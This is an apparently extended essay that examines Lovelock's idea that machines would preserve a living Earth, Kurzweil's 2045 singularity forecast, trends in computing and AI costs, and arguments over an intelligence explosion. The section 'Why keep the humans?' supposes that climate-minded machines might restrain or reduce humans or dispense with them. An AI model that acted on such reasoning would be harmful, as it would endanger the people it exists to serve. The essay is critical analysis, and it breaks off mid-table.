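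Over millions of years, Earth does seem to have a thermostat, but it may not need life. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain, which reacts with rock, and the carbon ends up on the sea floor as limestone. The reaction runs faster in warm, wet climates, so it removes more carbon dioxide when the planet is hot. Plants and microbes speed it up by breaking down rock, and shelled sea creatures now make most of the limestone. A lifeless Earth would therefore probably be warmer, with estimates ranging from a few degrees to tens of degrees. But as long as there were oceans, rain and rock would have locked up much of the carbon anyway, which weakens Lovelock's claim that Earth would be a hot, dead planet like Venus if life had never done so.

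Kirchner (2003) complained that defenders of Gaia largely ignored the evidence that living things also destabilise the climate. Thawing soils, for instance, release carbon dioxide and methane, which cause more thawing. A critique whose abstract appears on SciSpace rejects three claims of the Gaia hypothesis, namely that feedbacks from living things stabilise the environment, that they make it more suitable for life, and that natural selection should produce these feedbacks. It accepts that organisms greatly affect their surroundings.

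The British earth scientist Toby Tyrrell tested the Gaia hypothesis most thoroughly in his 2013 book *On Gaia*. He compared it with two rivals. In the first, geology and luck set the conditions and life merely copes with them. In the second, life and its environment change each other, but without tending to keep conditions favourable to life. He concluded that the second fits the evidence best. The climate has varied too widely to have been well regulated, and it has often been colder than would suit most life. Much of life is also short of usable nitrogen, although nitrogen makes up most of the air. Tyrrell thought that where organisms seem well matched to their surroundings, it is mainly because they have adapted to them.

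Doolittle returned to the question and suggested a way to make Gaia acceptable to Darwinians. The usual objection is that natural selection needs a population of competitors that reproduce, and there is only one Earth. He argued that selection can also work through survival alone. If some arrangements of living things and their surroundings last longer than others, those are the ones we will find later, even if none of them reproduces. Timothy Lenton and others have added that this selection can happen through a series of arrangements on one planet. An arrangement that upsets the climate tends to destroy itself, life recovers in a different arrangement, and the process repeats until a stable one arises.

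Selection by persistence makes a mild form of Gaia more plausible. It explains why an old living planet is likely to have a stable history, but it doesn't guarantee that life will keep the planet stable in future, as Lovelock wants. Watson, who worked with Lovelock on Daisyworld, came to an even more cautious view, on which our steady climate could be largely luck. The London Review of Books reports his suggestion that complex life could never have evolved on Earth without long-term climate regulation, so anyone able to ask about that regulation was bound to find that it had happened.

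If plants and plankton cool the planet at all, machines that want it cool have some reason to keep them. This argument relies on a weaker claim than Gaia, and few scientists would deny that claim. Wood and colleagues say it is no longer controversial that living things can affect the climate.

### The limit of 47 to 50°C

Lovelock calls it a remarkable chance that electronic and organic life have nearly the same upper temperature limit on Earth. He puts the limit at 50°C in one extract and 47°C in another, and supports it with several kinds of evidence that shouldn't be combined.

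Lovelock draws on an experiment from the 1940s, when he and his colleague Owen Lidwell burned their own skin to avoid using rabbits. A copper rod caused a burn in a minute at 50°C and in a second at 60°C, but below 50°C it caused no burn within five minutes. The figure of 47°C comes from weather charts for the summer of 2018, and he describes it as close to what people can bear. Both figures concern the effect of local temperatures on animal bodies, but he goes on to use 47°C as a limit for the average temperature of the whole planet, which is now about 15°C. By his own account, Port Augusta in Australia has already passed 47°C, reaching 49.5°C in January 2019.

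His remaining reason does apply to machines. He thinks that once the ocean surface reaches the 40s Celsius, water vapour will trap enough heat to start runaway warming that even silicon-based minds could not survive. This is somewhat plausible, because in some climate models the climate becomes unstable, or Earth starts to lose its water, at average temperatures not far above 40°C. But extra carbon dioxide alone would probably not cause a full runaway under today's Sun. Lovelock also warns of supercritical steam, a dense fluid that can dissolve rock. Water becomes supercritical only above 374°C and at more than 200 times normal air pressure, so this steam would form long after Earth had passed 47°C.

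Electronics themselves tolerate heat well. Lovelock allows that they could in theory stand perhaps 200°C. Ordinary processors run at up to about 100°C, and the instruments that oil companies lower into deep wells already work at close to 200°C in salty, high-pressure fluid. Engineers can seal circuits against their surroundings, which partly answers his point that a hot ocean planet would be too corrosive. Experimental silicon carbide circuits have run at around 500°C. Unlike animals, cyborgs that design themselves could choose such materials.

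Still, machines have a reason to prefer a cool Earth, because computers must shed the heat they produce and do so faster when the air is much colder than the chip. If a chip must stay below 90°C, it can be up to 75 degrees hotter than air at 15°C, but only 40 degrees hotter than air at 50°C. In the hotter air, the same cooling system would remove about half as much heat, so the machine would need better cooling or would have to compute less. This reason is much weaker than sharing a fatal limit with us, and it could equally be a reason to move somewhere colder.

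### Why keep the humans?

Even if machines needed a living planet, they would not necessarily need people. Plants, plankton and microbes account for nearly all the removal of carbon dioxide, and humans make up only about a ten-thousandth of the mass of living things. The reviewer in the London Review of Books thinks it "not at all clear that humans are necessary", and wonders whether the cyborgs might keep us around out of nostalgia or a sense of humour.

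Lovelock told Appleyard that humans would be "maintained, tolerated because of the useful things we do", as people keep plants, but he didn't say what those things were. At the moment, humans affect the climate mainly by heating it. When Powell pointed out that humans were doing a poor job of keeping things stable, Lovelock agreed that we were making mistakes and added that there were too many of us. A machine that aimed to keep the planet cool and agreed that there were too many humans would have a reason to restrain them or reduce their number.

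A better reason for machines to keep people is that machines still depend on them for parts, power and repairs. But this dependence has nothing to do with the climate, and it would end once machines became self-sufficient, as Lovelock's cyborgs are by definition.

Machines might not need other living things either. Lovelock told Appleyard that silicon life could not maintain Gaia by itself, and compared a slate roof with a nearby conifer on a hot day. The tree is cooler because it evaporates water. But the vapour releases that heat when it condenses higher up, so a cool tree is poor evidence of a cooler planet. And Lovelock himself expects the cyborgs to be good at geoengineering (large-scale projects to change the climate). Powell mentions his idea that they might cover large areas with mirrors, and The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* describes other kinds of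 geoengineering alongside the preservation of organic life.

The amount of cooling needed is large but not absurd. Earth reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it. It would have to reflect about 36% to offset a Sun 10% brighter, and there would be a billion years to make that change. A shade in space that blocked 9% of the sunlight would have the same effect. Beings thousands of times more intelligent than humans could presumably do either.

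In Lovelock's favour, a forest runs on sunlight, repairs itself and is already in place, while mirrors need upkeep and the planet would heat up quickly if they failed. A prudent machine would not scrap a working system before testing a replacement. This seems a good reason to keep plants and plankton for some time, though not for ever, and it has little bearing on whether machines would keep people.

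If the danger from the Sun is hundreds of millions of years away, it also gives nobody much reason to act now. The wait would feel even longer to cyborgs if, as Lovelock claims, they will think 10,000 times faster than we do, so that 500 million years would seem like five trillion. When Powell asked whether they would find a way to survive the Sun, Lovelock answered that they "may not worry" about a future so distant, which damages his argument because that worry is supposed to keep the peace.

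Even a shared and urgent interest would not guarantee cooperation. All humans have an interest in a stable climate, but they keep burning coal because each user gets the energy and bears only a small part of the warming. Lovelock writes of the cyborgs as if they would act together, yet he also says that natural selection will govern them. A cyborg that computed as much as it could and left the cooling to others might multiply faster than its more careful rivals. Dawkins made the same argument about plants when he objected to Gaia.

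Machines might also be a source of heat. The energy humans now use adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, which is negligible. If machines used a hundred times as much energy from nuclear power, which Lovelock favoured, the warming effect would be about as large as that of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

### Asteroids and volcanoes

Lovelock has a good reply to the problem of timing. In *Gaia's Fever* he compares Earth to a person of his own age, who can live comfortably but might not survive an accident. A young planet could recover from an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, but an old one is already harder to keep cool. It might lose so much life that the survivors could not start removing carbon dioxide again, and it would overheat permanently. Such a disaster could come at any time, so machines would have a reason to keep Earth cool from the start.

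Lovelock once doubted that a few degrees of warming mattered much. Earth was about 5 degrees warmer some 55 million years ago, when crocodiles lived in the polar oceans, and people in Singapore live comfortably at temperatures well above the global average. He changed his mind after thinking about asteroids, because a planet damaged by an impact might not survive a rise that a healthy one could withstand.

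Daisyworld behaves this way. With its sun 30% brighter than normal, the planet stays at 19.5°C as long as the daisies are there. If a disaster kills nearly all of them, the temperature jumps to about 47°C. A white daisy would be 5 degrees cooler, at 42°C, but daisies cannot grow above 40°C, so they never come back. With the sun only 10% brighter, the bare planet reaches just 34°C after the same disaster, and white daisies soon return. Both planets had seemed equally healthy before the disaster.

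Lovelock doesn't establish that Earth is already near such a point. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago, when the Sun was less than 1% dimmer than today, and life recovered. Life also recovered from the much worse extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, when the Sun was only 2 or 3% dimmer. Lovelock himself reports that a rock about a kilometre wide hit the South Pacific some 2 million years ago and did almost no lasting damage to life.

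He also claims that an impact is three times more likely for us than it was for the dinosaurs, because strikes became more frequent over the last 290 million years. But the first dinosaurs appeared about 230 million years ago, so by his dating of the increase, they faced the higher risk too.

Even if the risk is real, machines might not respond by looking after forests. They could deflect asteroids, which would protect them whatever Earth's temperature, prepare sunshades in advance, or keep copies of themselves away from Earth. Lovelock's reply gives machines a reason to care about the climate now rather than in the distant future, and it probably strengthens the case for keeping a variety of living things as insurance, but it does not add a reason to keep humans.

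Lovelock writes that "Gaia will keep the peace", but he never claims the arrangement would be permanent. He suggests the machines may later ask why they should stay on Earth, since oxygen is a nuisance to them and there is far too much water, and they might prefer Mars. If they stay, Powell reports, they might replace carbon-based life with their own equivalents, such as plants that generate electricity and trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. With green plants largely gone, oxygen levels would fall and the sky would turn from blue to brown. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock writes, and he doesn't expect the cyborgs to grieve for humans any more than we mourn the species we descend from.

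## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Unlike Lovelock, Kurzweil gives a date, 2045, which he calculates from the falling price of computing. He thinks the price will keep falling because of his law of accelerating returns. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, applies the law to all evolution, from the first cells to computer chips. For technology, it comes to this:

- People use the best tools of one generation to build the next, so progress speeds up. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, for example.
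- As a technology gives better value, people spend more on developing it, which speeds progress up further.
- Any one method, or paradigm, improves exponentially until it exhausts its potential. A new method then takes over and the growth continues.

Kurzweil's main evidence was the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. These machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical parts to integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only the fifth technology. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

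Kurzweil also thought that the overall rate of progress doubled every decade, so that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. This figure comes from counting each decade at the rate reached by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000. Nobody can measure a year of progress, so the part of the law worth testing is the price of computing, which can be measured in computations per second per dollar.

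### What makes the curve bend upwards

The essay includes a small mathematical model in which V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which gives ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time.

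To explain why the doubling time had shortened, he adds N, the amount people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially. Knowledge now grows at a rate proportional to N × V, so its percentage growth rises with spending. This produces double exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. (The formula he prints for this case has a slip in it. It amounts to raising a constant to the power t², which grows more slowly than a double exponential, but his equation does give a double exponential when solved correctly.)

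In this model, then, better technology produces a steady exponential, and all the acceleration beyond that comes from bigger budgets.

Growth in computing power per dollar seems to have stopped accelerating. Kurzweil reports in *The Singularity is Nearer* that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, and that the doubling time is about sixteen months. These figures are consistent, since 11,200 is about 13.5 doublings, which would take 18 years. They show exponential growth, but the double-exponential formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, about 20 times the gain he reports.

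### The 2045 calculation

Kurzweil worked out the date in his 2005 book. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by a research project on the future of AI, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ computations a second.
2. The world will by then spend about $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
3. One year's new computers will therefore perform 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ computations a second.
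4. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶. Kurzweil does not yet call this the singularity, because he thinks the expansion of intelligence is still too small.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ computations a second, so a year's spending will buy 10³⁵. This is a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and he considers that profound enough.

Kurzweil's figure for the brain is rough. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Joseph Carlsmith, in his 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, treated anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ as a serious possibility. Kurzweil's figure could therefore be off by a factor of 1,000.

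Kurzweil was right that even a very wrong estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by comparatively few years. If brains do 1,000 times more computation than he thought, computers need about ten more doublings to catch up, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At one doubling a year, the date moves from 2045 to 2055.

The doubling time matters much more. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings, so each would have to take less than six months for all of them to fit between 2031 and 2045.

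| Doubling time of computing per dollar | Delay if the brain estimate is 1,000 times too low | Time needed for 30 doublings | Date, starting from 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 months (needed for 2045) | 5 years | 14 years | 2045 |
| 1 year (Kurzweil's rate in 2001) | 10 years | 30 years | 2061 |
| 16 months (Kurzweil's rate in 2024) | 13 years | 40 years | 2071 |
| 2 years (roughly the rate for recent AI chips) | 20 years | 60 years | 2091 |

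In 2024 Kurzweil kept his date for the singularity, although the rate he then reported would put the last step of his calculation in the 2070s. He now describes the singularity as people extending their minds "many millions-fold". Even a millionfold extension would take 20 doublings, which at sixteen months each would last until the late 2050s.

The starting point may be too early as well. The RTX 4090, a graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2022 at $1,599, performs roughly 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations a second per $1,000. Reaching 10¹⁷ would take ten doublings, lasting until about 2035 at sixteen months each or 2042 at two years each.

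AI Impacts also asks why the singularity should come at a billion times human brainpower and not sooner. Kurzweil has no real answer, and the choice of threshold affects the date as much as the brain estimate does. A threshold of a million times would be reached ten doublings of computing power earlier. His date of 2045 is best read as the year by which something drastic should have happened if computing grows as he expects and more computing brings more intelligence.

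### S-curves and the choice of milestones

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the growth will stop much sooner. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, in which the rate depends on both how much growth has already happened and how much room is left. Rabbits in a fenced field, for example, multiply quickly until they run short of grass. The formula is X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))), where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness.

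Early on, an S-curve looks just like an exponential. When growth has reached 10% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only about 11% higher. Modis thinks people can tell the two apart at about 13%, when the ceiling is still about seven times the current level. He adds that a process below about a tenth of its ceiling cannot yet seriously affect society. On this view, if computing already does so, it can grow at most about 14-fold more, which is far too little for a singularity.

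This last step is weak. Computers were already changing society in 2005, and by Kurzweil's figures their performance per dollar has since improved 11,200-fold. Modis relied on a few examples, including American oil. Fracking, the kind of change in method that Kurzweil describes, later raised US oil output to record levels.

Kurzweil agrees that each method follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new method then starts another one, and that the whole series will level off only after the singularity. Modis answers that a series of S-curves lies within a larger S-curve, which must also level off. Both men therefore expect a ceiling and disagree about how high it is, which is very hard to estimate from the early part of the curve.

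Modis's own ceilings were too low. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off. Intel's Poulson, which he cited as that year's newest chip, had 3.1 billion transistors. A laptop processor that Apple released in 2023 has 92 billion, about 30 times as many. He also expected internet use to level off at 72% of Americans. Outside the United States and the European Union, he expected it to reach a ceiling of 33% within ten years, though he allowed for much more growth there eventually. More than 90% of Americans now use the internet, as do about three quarters of people worldwide.

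Modis also disputes whether history as a whole is speeding up. He combined lists of major events from thirteen sources, one of them his own, into a set of milestones from the origin of the universe to the present. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he concluded that the rate of change peaked around 1990. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he later argued that an exponential trend would have brought new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033.

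It is hard to give this much weight, because it depends on what counts as a milestone. The smartphone, gene editing and the neural networks behind today's chatbots could all qualify. Kurzweil's argument for acceleration has the same problem, since it uses similar lists. People remember and record recent events in more detail than remote ones, so a list made today would seem to show acceleration even if there had been none. Combining many lists doesn't help if their compilers share this bias.

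### From cheap computing to intelligence

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different objection in 2011. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy it, or build something equivalent from scratch (summarised in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*). They expected progress in understanding the brain to be very slow because of what they called the complexity brake. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, they argued, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become (quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*).

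Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book. His main answer was that the brain is less complicated than it looks. The genome, which contains the brain's design, compresses to about 50 million bytes, so the brain must repeat the same patterns many times. This is a fair reply to the idea that every circuit has its own design. But a short set of instructions can still produce something very hard to understand, and much of what a person knows comes from experience rather than genes.

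Kurzweil never claimed that hardware was enough. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, and argued that it would arrive in time because brain-scan resolution and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. AI Impacts points out that he never used these trends to calculate a date for the software that could be compared with the date for the hardware. Better scans also don't guarantee understanding. Biologists published a wiring diagram of a small worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and still cannot fully explain its behaviour from it.

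AI has since advanced without much help from neuroscience. Developers trained large neural networks on text, which is closer to the third of Allen's options. Kurzweil had also mentioned computers reading the world's literature in 2001, although he found brain scanning more compelling. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it has not slowed AI in the way Allen expected.

More computing helps these networks, but with diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's prediction error falls roughly as computing to the power −0.05. At that rate, cutting the error by a tenth takes about eight times as much computing. Progress can still be fast, because a small drop in error can bring a large gain in ability. But these diminishing returns mean that the 2045 calculation is wrong to treat a billion times more computing as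 a billion times more intelligence.

There is also evidence against the first part of the law, that each generation makes the next one easier to build. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the growth of several technologies with the number of people working on them. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Output per researcher had fallen by about 7% a year, even though researchers had far better computers.

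Kurzweil could reply that his law includes growing investment, so it allows for more researchers. The curve would still be exponential, but for a different reason. Chips kept improving because companies added researchers faster than the problems got harder. If the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would slow unless AI systems could take over the research.

### The population curve that reached infinity

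Extending a curve into the future can be misleading. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a formula to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They calculated that if growth continued in the same way, the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

An exponential can't do this, because its percentage growth stays the same. The three researchers supposed that people who communicate can cooperate against nature, so a larger population grows by a larger percentage, which makes its growth hyperbolic. Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and at first grow by 10% a year. The first grows exponentially and reaches about 2.5 after nine years and 2.7 after ten. The second's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so it reaches 2 after five years and 10 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten.

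Their formula for the population was 1.79 × 10¹¹ divided by the number of years left raised to the power 0.99, so the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left halves. It fitted two thousand years of estimates with a typical error of about 7%, and they gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years.

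| Middle of year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 3.2 billion | 3.6 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1994 | 5.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 15.5% | 1.0% |

The formula gives a population of about 1.7 trillion for early October 2026, but the actual population is about 8.3 billion. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the date is a month away and the population is still finite.

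The formula failed because people began to have fewer children. In 1960 women had about five each on average, and they now have just over two. Von Foerster and colleagues had wanted families of about this size, but thought controlling the birth rate would be extraordinarily difficult. In most countries it fell largely through the choices of families who had become richer, better educated and more urban, and who had access to contraception. Larger and more advanced societies had grown faster for centuries, and then the relationship reversed. The margin of 5.5 years did not account for this possibility, because it measured only how well the data fixed the date if the formula was right.

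The population's growth rate fell behind the formula before its total did. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population in 1994 was slightly above the formula's prediction, and later estimates put it about level. But by then it was growing only half as fast as the formula required. Checking the growth rate is also useful for computing. The price of computation still falls every year, but the doubling time has lengthened from twelve months to sixteen, which is a bad sign for a theory that predicts it will keep getting shorter.

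The comparison with Kurzweil has limits. Kurzweil writes that "exponential growth does not imply infinity", and in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) he explains that his metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not to an infinite point. His forecast therefore can't fail by predicting an infinite number of computers. Families also wanted fewer children as they grew richer, whereas companies have so far bought more computing as it got cheaper. And some extrapolations hold for a long time, as Moore's law did. Hyperbolic growth has reappeared in models of AI that improves AI, which Li and colleagues study. The dispute there is over whether the growth rate would rise with ability.

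### Better technology and bigger budgets

AI systems have used more and more computing since 2010, and at first sight this supports Kurzweil. But much of the increase comes from spending. The research organisation Epoch AI has measured several of the trends, which are roughly these:

| Trend | Change per year | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar from AI chips | 1.4 times more | Better technology |
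| Cost of the largest training runs | 2.4 times more | More spending |
| Computing used in the largest training runs | 4 to 5 times more | Both |
| Computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard | 3 times less | Better algorithms |

The first row implies a doubling about every two years, slower than Kurzweil's sixteen months. Part of the difference may be because he follows the best machine of each date, and what counts as a computation varies between these machines. For example, a chip can do more operations per second if each one uses less precise numbers.

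The computing used in the largest runs has doubled about every five and a half months, almost exactly the rate required in the last step of the 2045 calculation. But that calculation holds yearly spending at $10¹², so all the growth has to come from cheaper computing. If budgets stopped growing and nothing else changed, the doubling time would lengthen to about two years.

Budgets can't grow at this rate for long. At 2.4 times a year, a $1 billion training budget would reach about $1 trillion in eight years. Companies might pay for a few more years of such growth if they expect large enough profits, but they couldn't keep paying for it until 2045.

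Kurzweil's best defence is probably the improvement in algorithms, which his calculation leaves out. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Combined with chips whose performance per dollar doubles every two years, this makes a dollar go about four times as far each year, a doubling time of just under six months. If that lasted two decades, his timetable would be roughly right.

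*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, November 2025) gives reason to doubt that it will. The study separately tested some of the improvements made between 2012 and 2023. Most of the total gain came from the move from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing, so small models gained much less. Some of what looks like better software therefore depends on bigger training runs, which need bigger budgets.

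In *The Price of Progress*, also from November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found a similar split in what users pay. The price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming had fallen by a factor of five to ten a year. They attributed a factor of about three to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. This is much faster than Kurzweil's law requires. But much of the progress on the hardest tests came from models that cost more to run. Developers charge by the token, a short piece of text, and newer models often write far more tokens per answer. The total cost can therefore rise while the price per token falls. For example, it doubles if the price per token falls to a tenth and the model writes 20 times as many tokens.

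Higher spending can also make computing more expensive. From late 2025, demand from AI data centres contributed to a shortage of memory chips, and the price of ordinary computer memory more than doubled within months. Kurzweil had used memory as an example of exponential improvement. Such shortages usually end when manufacturers build new factories, but that takes years, and a company can double its orders in one year.

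Electricity could be a longer-lasting limit. According to Epoch AI, the power drawn by the largest training runs has more than doubled each year, even though chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. A run that drew 100 megawatts would draw about 100 gigawatts after ten yearly doublings, a fifth of the electricity the United States now uses. Developers can spread a run over several sites and build their own power stations, but they can't keep doubling its power every year for long.

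In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that computing would not approach the limits of matter and energy in this century, but his own figures for the 2040s suggest that it would. At the efficiency of the H100, a leading AI chip from 2022, even the 10²⁶ computations a second of the early 2030s would take about 70 terawatts, more than three times present human energy use. Chips will improve, but physics sets a minimum for the heat released when an ordinary computer erases a bit of information at room temperature. If each computation erased only one bit, 10³⁵ computations a second would still need about 290 terawatts, or about 15 times present human energy use. Kurzweil's 2005 book mentions reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and so in theory has no such minimum, but nobody has yet built a reversible computer that could replace ordinary chips.

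## Whether AI that improves AI would cause an intelligence explosion

Chip factories and power stations take years to build, which would slow any intelligence explosion that depended on better hardware. Software can change much faster. An AI system that found a better way to train its successor could use the improvement almost at once, on the same computers. Most recent work on the intelligence explosion is therefore about software, and about whether each improvement would bring the next one sooner or the gains would shrink.

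Authors use "intelligence explosion" in a strict and a loose sense. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it for any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, even if capabilities remain finite.

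### From Good to Chalmers

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines than people can. His argument gives a reason to expect improvement, but doesn't establish how large each improvement would be. If a machine designed a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designed one 5% better, and each later gain were half the one before, the machines would keep improving forever, but none would ever be more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar objection to Good, arguing that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or a necessary input runs short.

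The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity* (2010). He calls AI that is more intelligent than the most intelligent human AI+. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
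4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" can mean within centuries, so he claims much less than Kurzweil does.

He offers two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a kind of machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it on a computer. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. Both reasons support the possibility of human-level AI better than any particular date for it.

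Chalmers relies on an "extendible method" to get from there to AI+, meaning one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children reliably creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot simply adjust the process to produce a child more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Machine learning looks more extendible, since developers have improved their models for years with more computing power and better algorithms.

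The main doubt is whether there will be enough useful training data. Language models learned mostly from human writing, and Chan and colleagues point out that people may struggle to provide useful examples for a system that surpasses them. They also report that internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Self-play on problems with checkable answers makes up for part of this shortage, but it may not extend to fields such as biology, where checking an answer can require a slow and expensive experiment.

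The step from AI+ to AI++ assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems (the proportionality thesis). If every system could design a successor 10% better than itself, the 25th successor would be more than ten times as capable as the original and the 50th more than a hundred times. Chalmers's argument works even if intelligence isn't a single quantity, as long as some ability that helps to build better systems amplifies itself and the other abilities we care about rise along with it.

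Chalmers's defeaters come from either circumstances or motivation. Circumstances include a disaster or a shortage of resources. Motivation matters because the people or machines that could build a more intelligent system might not want to, or someone might actively prevent them. Chalmers thought motivation was a more likely obstacle than lack of capacity. Some of the policies that Chan and colleagues want governments to consider would be motivational defeaters, including limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period and ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres.

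### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad focuses on the step from AI+ to AI++. He gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI would grow fast enough for long enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

He first argues that the claim that machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent is extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence. This is fair, but fast improvement in software is no longer extraordinary in itself. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. The claim that this rate would keep rising still needs unusually strong evidence.

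Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Chip-makers, for example, came to need 18 times as many researchers to keep up the same pace of progress. This directly challenges the proportionality thesis, because a designer that is 10% better might face a problem that is 20% harder. Defenders reply that the chip industry had to recruit its extra researchers from a limited population, whereas better AI software would supply more AI researchers. Whether that supply would grow faster than the difficulty of the problems is an empirical question, and the growth model below shows what to measure.

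He also expects bottlenecks, since speeding up most of a process does little if one slow part remains, and he expects physical limits on computing to end the growth eventually. His opponents generally accept that there are limits, but think AI could go far beyond the human level before it reached them. That conclusion may be hasty. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth could stall at the limit of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, long before it reached the limit of intelligence itself.

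The last objection is that even exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. Ord replies that this depends on the scale. Chess players use Elo ratings, on which a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one and 800 points to about a hundred to one. A program that gains the same number of points every year is improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one, so the chess record doesn't show whether intelligence grows slowly or quickly.

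As evidence for proportionality, Chalmers compared the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person and observed that a fairly small difference in ability led to a huge difference in what they designed. Thorstad finds this unconvincing. I think most readers would agree that comparing two people in one period can't show that gains would continue over many generations of machines as the easier ideas ran out.

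### When growth runs away

In the simplest model, the capability of AI, A, grows each month by an amount proportional to A raised to some power b. If b is 1, a system twice as capable gains twice as much per month, so the percentage growth is constant and A grows exponentially. If b is below 1, percentage growth falls as A rises, so A grows more slowly than an exponential. If b is above 1, percentage growth keeps rising and A reaches infinity at a definite date, like the population in von Foerster's formula.

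It is easier to see this from doubling times. In the model, each doubling takes 2 to the power (1 − b) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| Each doubling takes | Value of b | Five doublings (32 times) | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times) | Twenty doublings (about a million times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% as long as the last | 1.32 | 40 months | 54 months | 59 months |
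| As long as the last | 1 | 60 months | 120 months | 240 months |
| 125% as long as the last | 0.68 | 98 months | 399 months | 4,115 months |

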